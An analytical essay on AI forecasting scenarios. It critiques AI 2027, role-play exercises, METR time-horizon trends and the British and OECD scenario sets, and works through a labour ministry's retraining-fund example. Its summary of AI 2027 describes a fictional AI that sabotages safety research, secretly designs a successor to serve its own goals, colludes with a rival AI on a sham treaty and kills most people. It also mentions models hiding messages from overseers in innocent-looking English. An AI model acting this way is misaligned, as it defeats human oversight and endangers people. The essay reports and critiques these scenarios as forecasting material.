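The main company in AI 2027 is the fictional OpenBrain. In 2025 and 2026 it builds enormous data centres and focuses on AI that can help with AI research. China is short of chips, so it brings its best researchers together around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's current model, Agent-2.

In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which programs better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. Even so, algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. This speedup rises to 10 times in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September.

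Meanwhile the models become less trustworthy. OpenBrain mostly trains them to succeed at difficult tasks, and it can only check their honesty where the right answer is easy to verify. By September its newest model, Agent-4, cares about research and influence and treats the company's rules as an obstacle. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better safety work, so the researchers suspect that Agent-4 has been spoiling that work on purpose. The evidence isn't conclusive, but someone leaks it to the press and the public is furious. Government officials join OpenBrain's managers on an oversight committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

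In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and gains their trust. American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own side to build weapons and robot factories, then negotiate a treaty that replaces them with a single system. The treaty is a sham because the new system shares the goals of the two AIs that designed it. In 2030 the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

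In the slowdown ending, the United States gathers its computing power into one project and brings in outside researchers. According to TBPN Digest's *ai 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), OpenBrain also switches to designs whose reasoning people can read, so they can catch misbehaviour as it emerges. The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee. Even this ending is only partly hopeful, because power passes to a small group of technology executives and government officials, an arrangement Alexander described as technofeudalism.

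The AI Futures Project explains the basis for much of this in boxes beside the story. The table sorts the main links by what supports them.

| Link | Main support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Agents improve and data centres grow until the end of 2026 | Trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores | Trends can break, though these had few years to run |
| AI replaces human programmers in March 2027 | A model that extends the trend in time horizons | Nobody knows what time horizon this requires |
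| China steals Agent-2 | Judgement, with a technical account of how spies might do it | Depends on how fast security improves |
| AI surpasses humans at every task by December 2027 | A model of research speed | The authors think progress in 2027 could be five times slower or faster |
| Agent-4 develops hidden goals | Judgement, with some evidence from experiments on real models | Researchers don't agree on what goals such systems would have |
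| Governments take more control but keep racing | Judgement, informed by role-play exercises | Exercises produce very different results |
| Everything after the committee's vote | Judgement | The authors compare it to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player |

The range in the fourth row is wide. The progress that the story places in 2027 would take about ten weeks if it happened five times faster, and five years if it happened five times more slowly. A government could do far more in five years than in ten weeks.

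Jedlička's question about organised resistance also applies here. In AI 2027, ten thousand people demonstrate in Washington in 2026, and by July 2027 only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain while 60% disapprove. The scenario gives a mechanism that a reader can dispute, in which this hostility helps create the oversight committee but doesn't stop the race, because officials fear losing to China.

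Other events are less well explained. In June most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Yet in October the White House considers replacing the chief executive and backs down because the same staff protest. Employees usually have power because their employer needs them, and by then OpenBrain hardly needs its staff. The White House might have feared the publicity, but the story doesn't include that explanation.

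### Letting players choose the steps

An author working alone has to decide what every government and company does, and can easily give a rival whatever move suits the plot. Role-play leaves those decisions to players on opposing sides, who choose their next moves after a facilitator describes the situation. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviewed ways of exploring the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and concluded that realistic role-play was getting too little attention. This work led directly to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act for AI companies and governments. Avin also noted that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail a session, and that the quality of the result depends heavily on who takes part and how skilled the facilitator is.

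The exercise behind AI 2027 takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports more than 30 sessions, whose players have included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just automated programming and China has stolen its model. The team starts there because it considers this the last part of the story that comes close to a robust prediction. It expects major governments to consider extreme measures after that point.

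Most sessions end with superintelligence. In some of them, governments do little and the leading company takes over. Whether the AI follows human intentions varies. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

If people who know the subject can start from the same position and reach such different outcomes, then the technology at the start doesn't determine what follows, and AI 2027 could have gone many other ways after April. That is a reason not to put much weight on the exact course it takes.

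The regularities are less informative because the game's setup explains some of them. Cyberattacks in every session are unsurprising when the game opens just after one side has stolen the other's most valuable software. Someone also has to decide how fast research advances once AI does the programming, and if they choose a fast rate, most sessions will produce superintelligence whatever the players do. The exercise can't provide evidence that the theft or automated programming will happen, because both have already happened when play begins.

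The number of sessions doesn't give reliable odds either. Suppose the two governments never sign a treaty in 30 sessions. Even if each session were an independent trial, the chance of a treaty in any one session could still be almost 10%, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. And that figure would only describe how often players sign treaties in this game.

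The labour ministry could hold a smaller exercise, with players for an insurer, a union, an AI supplier and the ministry itself. Its rules would matter as much as its players:

- If nobody plays the union, a strike happens only when the facilitator thinks of one.
- If the insurer moves every month and parliament once a year, the insurer will usually finish automating before any law passes. Parliaments really are slow, so the rule may be fair, but the ministry should tell readers that the result depends on it.
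- A real union official will know how long the strike fund would last. A consultant playing the same part may call a strike that no union could afford.

The ministry can replay the game with one rule changed, as planners can change one score in a cross-impact table. If the insurer wins when parliament sits once a year but not when parliament can pass an emergency law, the speed of legislation deserves more attention than the insurer's choice of software.

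### Ten likely steps

The main objection to step-by-step scenarios is that the whole story can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | All of 10 steps | All of 20 steps |
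|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |

AI 2027 describes many more than twenty events, and few of them are as likely as 90%, so the whole story is unlikely to come true. Kokotajlo agrees. He told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that its author is bound to get many things wrong.

Readers may not notice this, because people tend to overrate detailed stories, especially well-written ones. Alexander's prose made AI 2027 easier to read, but it didn't make the events more likely. Avin similarly warned that there is no reason to expect fiction that entertains an audience to also be a useful guide to the future.

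There are three replies, and each answers part of the objection.

A scenario can be useful without being right in every detail, because planners mainly need to know whether their plans would survive something like it. Sarma and colleagues observe that military planners already work this way. This is a good defence of scenarios used to test plans, but it doesn't support scenarios offered as predictions, such as the one by the AI Futures Project, which gave its goal as "predictive accuracy".

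Many details also make no difference to the outcome, or have substitutes that would lead to the same outcome. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, and when one doesn't happen, something else has the same effect half the time. The chance of getting past each step is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the chance of reaching the same outcome rises from 35% to 60%. In his 2021 story, for example, Kokotajlo expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games such as the board game Diplomacy. Developers still created agents, but used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

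The AI Futures Project treats one of its own steps this way. In its story, Agent-3 reasons in long strings of numbers that people can't read. The story depends on overseers being unable to follow the model's reasoning, but not on this particular technique. The team says that models might instead think in an efficient artificial language, or learn to write innocent-looking English that hides messages to other models, and that overseers would be equally unable to follow either. But it also concedes that the models that first automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. People would then notice bad behaviour much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic.

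The last reply is that a vague alternative also depends on a series of steps but doesn't state them. An official who says that "the labour market will adjust by 2032" is assuming that new occupations will appear, that clerks will be able to learn them, that employers will prefer clerks to AI agents, and that wages will stay high enough to live on. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41%.

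However, the official's claim is still more probable than a detailed story, because it also covers other ways the labour market could adjust, such as clerks retiring early or the working week getting shorter. The reply only shows that the official should name at least one path, so that others can see what the claim depends on.

### Critics and the authors' answers

Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo in 2026, told him that many readers had asked why they should trust a science-fiction story, and that parts of AI 2027 had read like science fiction to her too. She found some events in the second half implausible, and said she becomes more sceptical the further a prediction departs from anything in human history.

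Kokotajlo replied that detailed stories complement ordinary forecasting. Writing down every stage may show that a possibility that sounded absurd consists of reasonable steps, or that one that sounded sensible has gaps that nobody can fill. Stories also help when people arguing about "fast" and "slow" progress misunderstand each other, because each can point to the events they expect.

He thought people often misjudge which claims are extraordinary. He argued that economists who say an economy can't grow by more than 10% a year would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution by the same reasoning, and he noted that rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

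The rabbits show that very fast growth is physically possible, but they don't show that it will happen in 2028. In the race ending, a robot economy that year could double in about twelve months without outside help. The AI Futures Project supports this partly by noting that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But that factory isn't making another factory, and the team says such growth is hard to predict.

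Kokotajlo's forecasting record supports the first half of AI 2027 better than the second. He told Collier that the success of his 2021 essay should count for something, but that AI 2027 contains more technological transitions than the essay did and is probably harder to get right.

The criticism that led to the most changes was titotal's attack, described earlier, on the model behind the March 2027 date for automated programming. In July 2025, the team added a note to the scenario saying that a round of updates had moved the median date back by a year and a half. In December, it added another saying that it had replaced a graph because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly. The team did not change the dates in the story.

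A reader can't correct the scenario by adding a few years to every date, because how plausible the steps are depends on when they happen. The team considers the theft of Agent-2 plausible because no AI company is likely to have good enough security in the near future. If AI automates programming in 2030 instead, OpenBrain has three more years to protect its models and China has three more years to make its own chips. China might then not need to steal a model, or might not be able to.

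The AI Futures Project also promised to pay people $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality alternative scenario. An alternative scenario is more useful than a general complaint because it shows the first event on which the critic and the authors disagree.

### A story as a recommendation

In July 2026 the team used the same form in *AI 2040: Plan A* to recommend a course of action, describing it year by year up to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the main proposal as a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. AI 2027 is predictive and Plan A is normative, in the three-part classification of scenarios described earlier.

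The arithmetic of combined steps applies differently to a scenario that recommends a course of action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States makes only good choices in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves believably and tries to cheat when it would benefit. Nobody can refute a recommendation by saying that the government is unlikely to follow it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. But critics can object that steps outside US control are unlikely, such as China's agreement, which the team spent much of its time trying to justify.

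The plan depends heavily on the team's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The team also estimates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which gives both countries time to solve the safety problems before a hidden project could overtake them. If inspectors found only 90% of the chips, the hidden share would be almost seven times as large, and the countries might run out of time.

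### Marking the steps that matter

Authors rarely say which of their events are essential, but a reader can work it out in five stages. The examples come from the race ending of AI 2027.

1. **Write the conclusion in one sentence.** Here it is that AI systems with goals of their own take control away from people.
2. **Remove each event in turn and ask whether the conclusion still follows.** AI 2027 describes spies copying Agent-2 from about 25 servers, each of which leaks roughly 4% of it. The committee votes 6–4. The same things would follow if the spies used 50 servers or the vote were 7–3, so these details are illustration.
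3. **Look for substitutes for the events that remain.** China's theft matters because it keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain. A Chinese breakthrough or a strong American competitor would create similar pressure, so the essential step is only that OpenBrain has a close rival.
4. **Record what supports each essential step, and estimate its chance given the earlier ones.** The support may be a trend, a model, an exercise or judgement. An exercise can't support anything that its designers built into the starting position.
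5. **Multiply the chances, and write another branch at the weakest step.** The race ending needs roughly five things to happen. AI takes over AI research, progress becomes too fast for people to oversee, training produces hidden goals, the developers carry on despite the warning signs because a rival is close, and the AI gains enough physical power before anyone stops it. If each has an 80% chance, the path as a whole has a 33% chance. At 60% each, it has an 8% chance. Someone who gives four of the steps 80% but hidden goals only 20% gets the same 8%, and should write the branch in which training works.

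## What scenarios assume will stay the same

A reader who checks every event in a scenario can still miss what its author took for granted. In the three office scenarios, for example, labour law stays the same because nobody considered whether it might change.

Stability assumptions like this one concern the rate of AI progress, institutions and policy, public attitudes, and the categories a scenario uses to describe the world.

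### Four things that authors hold constant

A planner who assumes "the same rate of progress" may mean that AI systems will stay about as capable as they are now, or that they will keep improving at the present pace. The second assumption allows for change but holds its pace constant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports a finding by METR that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check that explanation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had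 several plausible interpretations.

The Government Office for Science states some of its institutional assumptions openly. It assumes that the UK government takes no new action and, in its high-adoption scenarios, that Britain keeps its access to foreign AI models. In every scenario, it also assumes that neither regulation nor a public backlash has stopped events from unfolding as described. Yet policy can change quickly. The office notes that since 2023 the United States has moved from prioritising safety to pursuing growth with little regulation. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading developers to slow down voluntarily, and three of its main rivals supported him. This does not mean that they will slow down, but anyone writing a scenario in which developers always race now has to explain why the call came to nothing.

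Authors often let public opinion change while holding its effects constant. In the British Take-Off scenario, unemployment exceeds recession levels, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and crowds protest, but adoption still scores 4 out of 5. This resembles the passive public that Jedlička criticised, although here it results partly from the decision to leave out British policy. The Government Office for Science commissioned a public engagement exercise to find out how people saw its 2023 scenarios, but such an exercise records attitudes at one date and can't show how they would change after many people lost their jobs.

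Categories are the hardest assumption to notice because they determine what planners look at. On the OECD's nine indicators, the top level means roughly human performance, so a system that far surpasses people gets the same score as one that matches them. The labour ministry has a similar problem with job titles. If one employee supervises AI agents that settle claims, draft contracts and keep accounts, official figures could show no claims clerks even though some of the former clerks still work there. In *Strategic foresight in a changing world*, Wayland (2015) sorts change into incremental, contextual, structural and foundational types and argues that planners need different methods to explore them. The scheme draws on experience in corporate strategy and doctoral research, and Wayland presents it as a concept she has not tested.

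### Why planners prefer continuity

*Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of global social and environmental scenarios, calls the preference for smooth change *continuity bias*. It defines a discontinuity as a significant shift in how a system is organised and behaves. A shock doesn't count if the system soon returns to its old course. A recession could be a discontinuity if insurers never hired clerks again afterwards, but not if it only delayed automation by a year.

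According to the critique, only one major set of global scenarios made such shifts prominent. In the 1990s the Global Scenarios Group described worlds that kept their present structure, declined into disorder, or changed their institutions and values for the better. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios from its emissions scenarios. Later climate scenarios had broader storylines, but the changes they simulated were still smooth.

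*Global Discontinuity* gives four reasons for this:

- Many analysts believe that history moves gradually, or hope that surprises average out over time.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate. The critique quotes Philip van Notten and colleagues on the "generally negative connotation" that discontinuity has for people who develop scenarios.
- Governments take part in many of these studies, and cautious officials from different countries have to agree on the result.
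- Researchers fit their models to past data, and the equations then carry past patterns into the future.

The last reason applies directly to the equations for AI research described earlier, which have no term for a strike or a treaty.

The critique bases these reasons on collective experience, so the list is an informed diagnosis and not a measurement. It also concedes that business and military planners may pay more attention to surprises. But it goes too far in calling continuity arguably the least plausible future of all. That claim is about the whole world over many decades, and a labour ministry planning next year's budget would do badly if it assumed that most things were about to change.

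*Writing on the Wall* (van Notten, 2005) supports the narrower claim that scenario studies do not routinely consider discontinuities. Van Notten also warns against a common overreaction, which is to treat recent shocks as evidence that discontinuities have become more frequent, when they were always common. Twenty-five years before he wrote, few Europeans expected the collapse of communism, a reunited Germany or a single currency. He advises organisations to encourage curiosity about possible discontinuities among their own people, because commissioning a scenario study is not enough.

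A *hidden discontinuity* is a break that develops gradually, from a slow process or from several trends that look unremarkable separately. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks and 10% of them leave each year. Safer cars reduce the number of claims by 3% a year. AI settles more of the simple claims, so the share that needs a person falls by 8% a year. Better software also cuts the time a clerk spends on each remaining claim by 8% a year.

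Any one of these trends alone would leave the insurer recruiting, because clerks leave faster than the work shrinks. Together, they reduce the work by 18% a year, since 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.82. After one year the insurer needs 821 clerks and still has 900. After five years it needs 373 and would have 590 even if it had hired nobody. An employer that was always short of staff now has to dismiss people, although nothing dramatic has happened. A planner who plotted the three trends on separate charts would not foresee this.

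### What Britain had to revise

The two British sets of scenarios, published in 2023 and 2026, come close to a natural experiment on assumptions about what will stay the same, because one office used the same method both times to describe the year 2030. Comparing them shows which parts of the 2023 work lasted, although the office also made some changes because peer reviewers had asked for them.

The Government Office for Science reviewed its five critical uncertainties, decided that they still covered the main questions, and mostly kept them. It gave job losses their own axis, moved constraints such as computing power under capability, and renamed some axes. It then rewrote all the evidence and every scenario.

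| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes in scores | Office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1, adoption down from 2 to 1 | AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and developers could find new uses for existing systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 | The scenario now describes a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
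| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 | Uncontrolled systems and an AI race are central to the story |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario | The set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

These changes have different causes. The office could have corrected the adoption score for AI Disrupts the Workforce in 2023, because AI could hardly replace workers across the economy if few firms used it. The changes in the first two rows reflect how AI developed after 2023. That year, the office could still imagine a 2030 in which AI had disappointed. By 2026, its slowest scenario had AI writing nearly all code and completing some tasks that would take an experienced person days.

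Much of this shift doesn't show in the scores, because the office sets each scale relative to the time of writing. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1 for capability, but a 1 in the new set means systems well beyond those of 2026. A minister comparing their charts might conclude that expectations hadn't changed. Anyone who compares scenario sets from different years therefore has to compare the descriptions rather than the scores.

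The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability when it adapted the new set of scenarios. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out both scenarios in which progress slows. That choice suits a department that mainly wants to know how to use and govern advanced AI. But the choice turned a critical uncertainty into a stability assumption, so the exercise couldn't show which health plans would fail if AI improved more slowly than expected.

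### From four minutes to 12 hours

The Government Office for Science illustrates the pace of change with METR's time horizons. At a success rate of around 50%, the time horizon of leading models on software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is about a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months.

A planner in March 2024 who assumed a constant pace would have got very different answers depending on the pace chosen.

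| Assumed doubling time | Horizon expected in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 4 minutes |
| 7 months | 39 minutes |
| 4 months | 3.6 hours |
| 3 months | 13.5 hours |

The estimate that task lengths double about every seven months was a reasonable summary of several years of data, but a forecast based on it would have been too low by a factor of 18. The British report's evidence annex still uses that estimate, although the figures in its introduction imply a doubling time less than half as long.

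These horizons are rough estimates. METR (2026) used only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. Its confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. The doubling time would be 3.5 months if the true horizon for February 2026 was six hours, and 2.7 months if it was 24 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which would reduce a 12-hour horizon to a little under eight hours.

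Human completion times are uncertain too. In November, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

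Equal proportional increases in task length may also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in how difficult they are for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The British comparison starts at four minutes, so about 2.9 of its 7.5 doublings took place below 30 minutes. Spreading the whole period over the other 4.6 would give five months per doubling, which is still faster than the seven-month trend. This is only a crude check, because that trend may include some easy doublings too.

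The measure has also been running out of difficult tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. Its next major update, in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

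According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A scenario that extends one trend to all office work assumes that judgement will improve as quickly as programming.

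### The OECD's plateau

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario went out of date so quickly partly because of how the OECD set its limits. Hobbs and colleagues set the 2030 levels by doubling the task lengths that AI could already manage, based on evidence up to October 2025. For software, this raised the length from about two hours to four.

The ceiling was only one doubling above AI's level at the OECD's cut-off, so at the seven-month doubling time that the OECD itself reported, AI would have reached it in about May 2026. Progress was faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a month after the cut-off, and METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, as Aigazine reported. The confidence interval ran from just under two hours to more than 20, so that result alone didn't prove that AI had passed the ceiling, but the 12-hour figure for February makes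 it hard to doubt.

AI has therefore exceeded the scenario's figure for software, but progress could still stop at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues compare their plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Engineers can measure that limit, but nobody knows at what level limits such as smaller gains from larger models might stop AI, and current capabilities aren't enough to work it out.

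In August 2026, the appliedAI Institute, which maintains three projections of AI progress over the next 36 months, gave a plateau a 5% probability. That is low, but a ministry might well prepare for such a risk if the consequences were serious. The plateau scenario would stay usable for longer if it specified the date when progress stops instead of a fixed level. For example, "AI stops improving in mid-2027, at whatever level it has then reached" remains usable even if the horizon doubles several times before that date.

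### The case for continuity

AI can improve quickly without everything else changing as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's paper *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case for this. On this view, a scenario can reasonably hold institutions and working habits roughly constant over a few years, even if it can't do the same for AI test scores.

Data on British businesses provide some support. The Government Office for Science reports that the share using AI has more than doubled since late 2023 but is still about one in four, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than one employee in twelve would be using AI at work. The true share may be higher because large firms have adopted it faster. Comparing this doubling with a 180-fold rise in time horizons would be misleading, because the share of firms can't exceed 100%. The stronger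 evidence is that most firms still don't use systems already capable of useful work.

Consumers have adopted AI much faster. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users within a year of its release and 800 million by October 2025. At a comparable stage, mobile phone subscriptions grew less than a quarter as fast. Slow adoption is therefore a better assumption for insurers, which have to reorganise departments and answer for mistakes, than for their customers, who only have to open an app. Customers who use AI to write complaints and challenge decisions could change a claims department's work before its managers adopt any AI.

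Even AI developers find that test results overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated from its tests that AI could complete half of tasks that would take a person 12 hours. OpenAI's success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that popular forecasts badly exaggerate AI's present abilities, and that the gap is widening.

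Naam is right about the level, but the same figures show rapid improvement. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. They were doing better on tasks twice as long, which implies that the length of task they could complete at those success rates doubled in less than seven months. Naam's claim about slow growth between June and October concerns the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. An insurer may care more about that measure, since it can't use a system that gets half its insurance claims wrong.

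Defenders of continuity also argue from history. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) finds no true singularity among events from the invention of writing to the internet. Societies eventually absorbed every one through new rules and institutions. But this can take a long time. By his own account, the spread and governance of printing took decades, and his list includes the Black Death. A change that looks continuous over two centuries can still ruin people in its first ten years, the period for which a labour ministry is responsible.

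Makrehchi also gives planners five tests for whether AI is leaving the normal pattern: whether simple trends still predict performance; whether AI improves itself without human oversight; whether audits and similar controls still reduce harm; whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress; and whether labour markets, education and law can adapt within years. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown much faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. METR found that people still control research at Anthropic, although AI causes most of the acceleration there, and METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. The last test has barely begun, because most British firms have not yet adopted AI.

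This evidence suggests treating the four assumptions differently. A constant rate of progress is hard to defend even for two years, while a constant rate of business adoption may be tolerable for that long. The Government Office for Science uses historical comparisons to vary adoption across its five scenarios. AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the Slow Burn scenario, the internet in Open Frontier, and smartphones in Augmented Growth. In the other two, it spreads faster than any precedent. But none of the scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, so a ministry that finds the case for continuity persuasive should add one in which most offices still work much as they did in 2026.

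### When to rebuild

Planners can manage stability assumptions by writing them down alongside the scenarios. Each entry should include the condition held constant, its state on a given date, and the evidence that would show it has changed. The table gives example entries for the labour ministry.

| Held constant | State when written | What would break it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software horizons double every three months | 12 hours in February 2026 | Two successive measurements differ from the trend by more than a factor of two | Reset the capability levels |
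| Labour law | The law in December 2026 | Parliament starts to debate limits on automation | Rewrite how employers behave |
| Customers accept decisions by AI | A survey from the same month | Insurers start to advertise that people decide every claim | Add a scenario with low adoption |
| Claims clerk is a separate occupation | Insurers' current job advertisements | Insurers advertise jobs that combine claims, contracts and accounts | Rebuild the set with new categories |

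The factor of two in the first row comes from METR's margin of error. A narrower limit would make the ministry revise its scenarios because of noise.

Scenarios should carry the date of their evidence rather than their publication date. The OECD's evidence was four months old when its paper appeared, and AI had passed the software ceiling in the meantime. Britain wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 but published it in April 2025. Ministries that began using it then might have planned to review it in two or three years, although its picture of AI was already well over a year old.

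The responses in the last column take different amounts of work. If only a number has changed, planners can replace it and keep the story, as long as the story's causes would still operate at the new level. If a mechanism has failed, they need to rewrite the scenarios that depend on it. If the categories no longer fit, they should rebuild the whole set. They may notice this when two scenarios become hard to tell apart or when important events fit none of them. The British office merged two of its 2023 scenarios because they overlapped so much.

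Planners can estimate how long the lowest capability scenario will last by counting the doublings between the present level and the scenario's ceiling, then multiplying by the doubling time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a doubling every three months, progress would reach a ceiling of 48 hours in six months. For the scenario to last two years, the ceiling would have to be 3,072 hours, or 256 times the present level. That is about a year and a half of full-time work, which is too high to call a plateau. The ministry can either rebuild the scenario twice a year or define it by the date on which progress stops.

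The ministry should also review the entries on a fixed date, even if they all still hold. In the example of the insurer with 1,000 clerks, 10% of the clerks left every year and each trend on its own reduced the work by less than that, so an alarm set at 10% for each trend would never have gone off. Someone would have had to multiply the three trends together to find that the insurer had 79 clerks too many after the first year.

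## Testing plans against scenarios and choosing triggers

Once the labour ministry has an up-to-date set of scenarios, officials can compare plans by imagining how they would carry out each one in each scenario and noting where it works or fails. A plan can also include a *trigger*, an observable event or measured level, fixed in advance, at which the plan must change.

### Three funds in three futures

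Suppose the ministry wants to retrain clerks who lose their jobs to AI. It could set up a small fund, a large fund, or a small fund that expands if a trigger is met. Officials score each option from 0 to 10 in three scenarios, weighing the help workers get against the money wasted. The scores are invented.

| Fund | Slow progress | Continuing progress | Very fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 | 4 | 0 |
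| Large | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Expands on a trigger | 7 | 7 | 5 |

If progress is slow, few clerks need help and a large fund pays for empty classrooms. If it is very fast, a small fund runs out of money almost at once. The expanding fund never gets the top score, because the ministry has to pay colleges to hold places in reserve and some clerks still have to wait.

*Regret* is the gap between an option's score in a scenario and the best score any option gets there. Under slow progress, the best score is 9 and the large fund scores 3, so the fund's regret is 6.

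| Fund | Slow | Continuing | Very fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Large | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Expands on a trigger | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A ministry that wants to limit its worst mistake would choose the expanding fund. This rule needs no probabilities, so it suits a set of scenarios like the British one, which has none. A ministry with probabilities can instead average the scores, weighted by probability. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave roughly 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. With those probabilities, the small fund averages 5.4, the large one 5.9 and the expanding one 6.7.

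The expanding fund depends on its trigger firing at the right time. If the trigger fires too late under very fast progress, the fund's score there falls to 0 and its largest regret becomes 7, which makes the large fund the safest choice. The expanding fund would still have a slightly higher average score, 6.0 against 5.9. A false alarm under slow progress is almost as bad, because the ministry ends up with something like the large fund, which scores 3 there and has a regret of 6.

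Regret also depends on which scenarios are in the set. The Department of Health and Social Care left out both slow scenarios when it adapted the British set. If the labour ministry did the same, the large fund's regret would be zero. An extreme scenario can have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners who always point to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The cost of that spending is harder to see, because nobody can count the projects that never got the money.

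### What the fund would act on

Officials can't score a retraining fund against the statement "office employment falls by a fifth". They need to know why it falls:

- If insurers dismiss clerks while care homes are short of staff, retraining can move people from one to the other.
- If managers simply stop replacing clerks who leave, as in the moderate office scenario, there are hardly any dismissed clerks to retrain. The people who lose out are graduates who can't find a first job, and a fund for dismissed workers doesn't reach them.
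- If every office occupation shrinks at once, there may be nothing to retrain for. Sarma and colleagues consider this possible, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

The Take-Off scenario from the British Government Office for Science is detailed enough to test a plan against. It describes new jobs that rely on manual skill, physical presence or human contact, or that regulation reserves for people. A fund that pays for training in care work might therefore help some clerks.

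Suppose the officials decide that very fast progress would leave almost no suitable jobs, and cut the large and expanding funds' scores in that column to 1. The expanding fund still has the lowest maximum regret, at 2. But all three options now fail under very fast progress, and the regret table doesn't show this because it compares them only with one another. The ministry needs an option that isn't on the list, such as longer income support.

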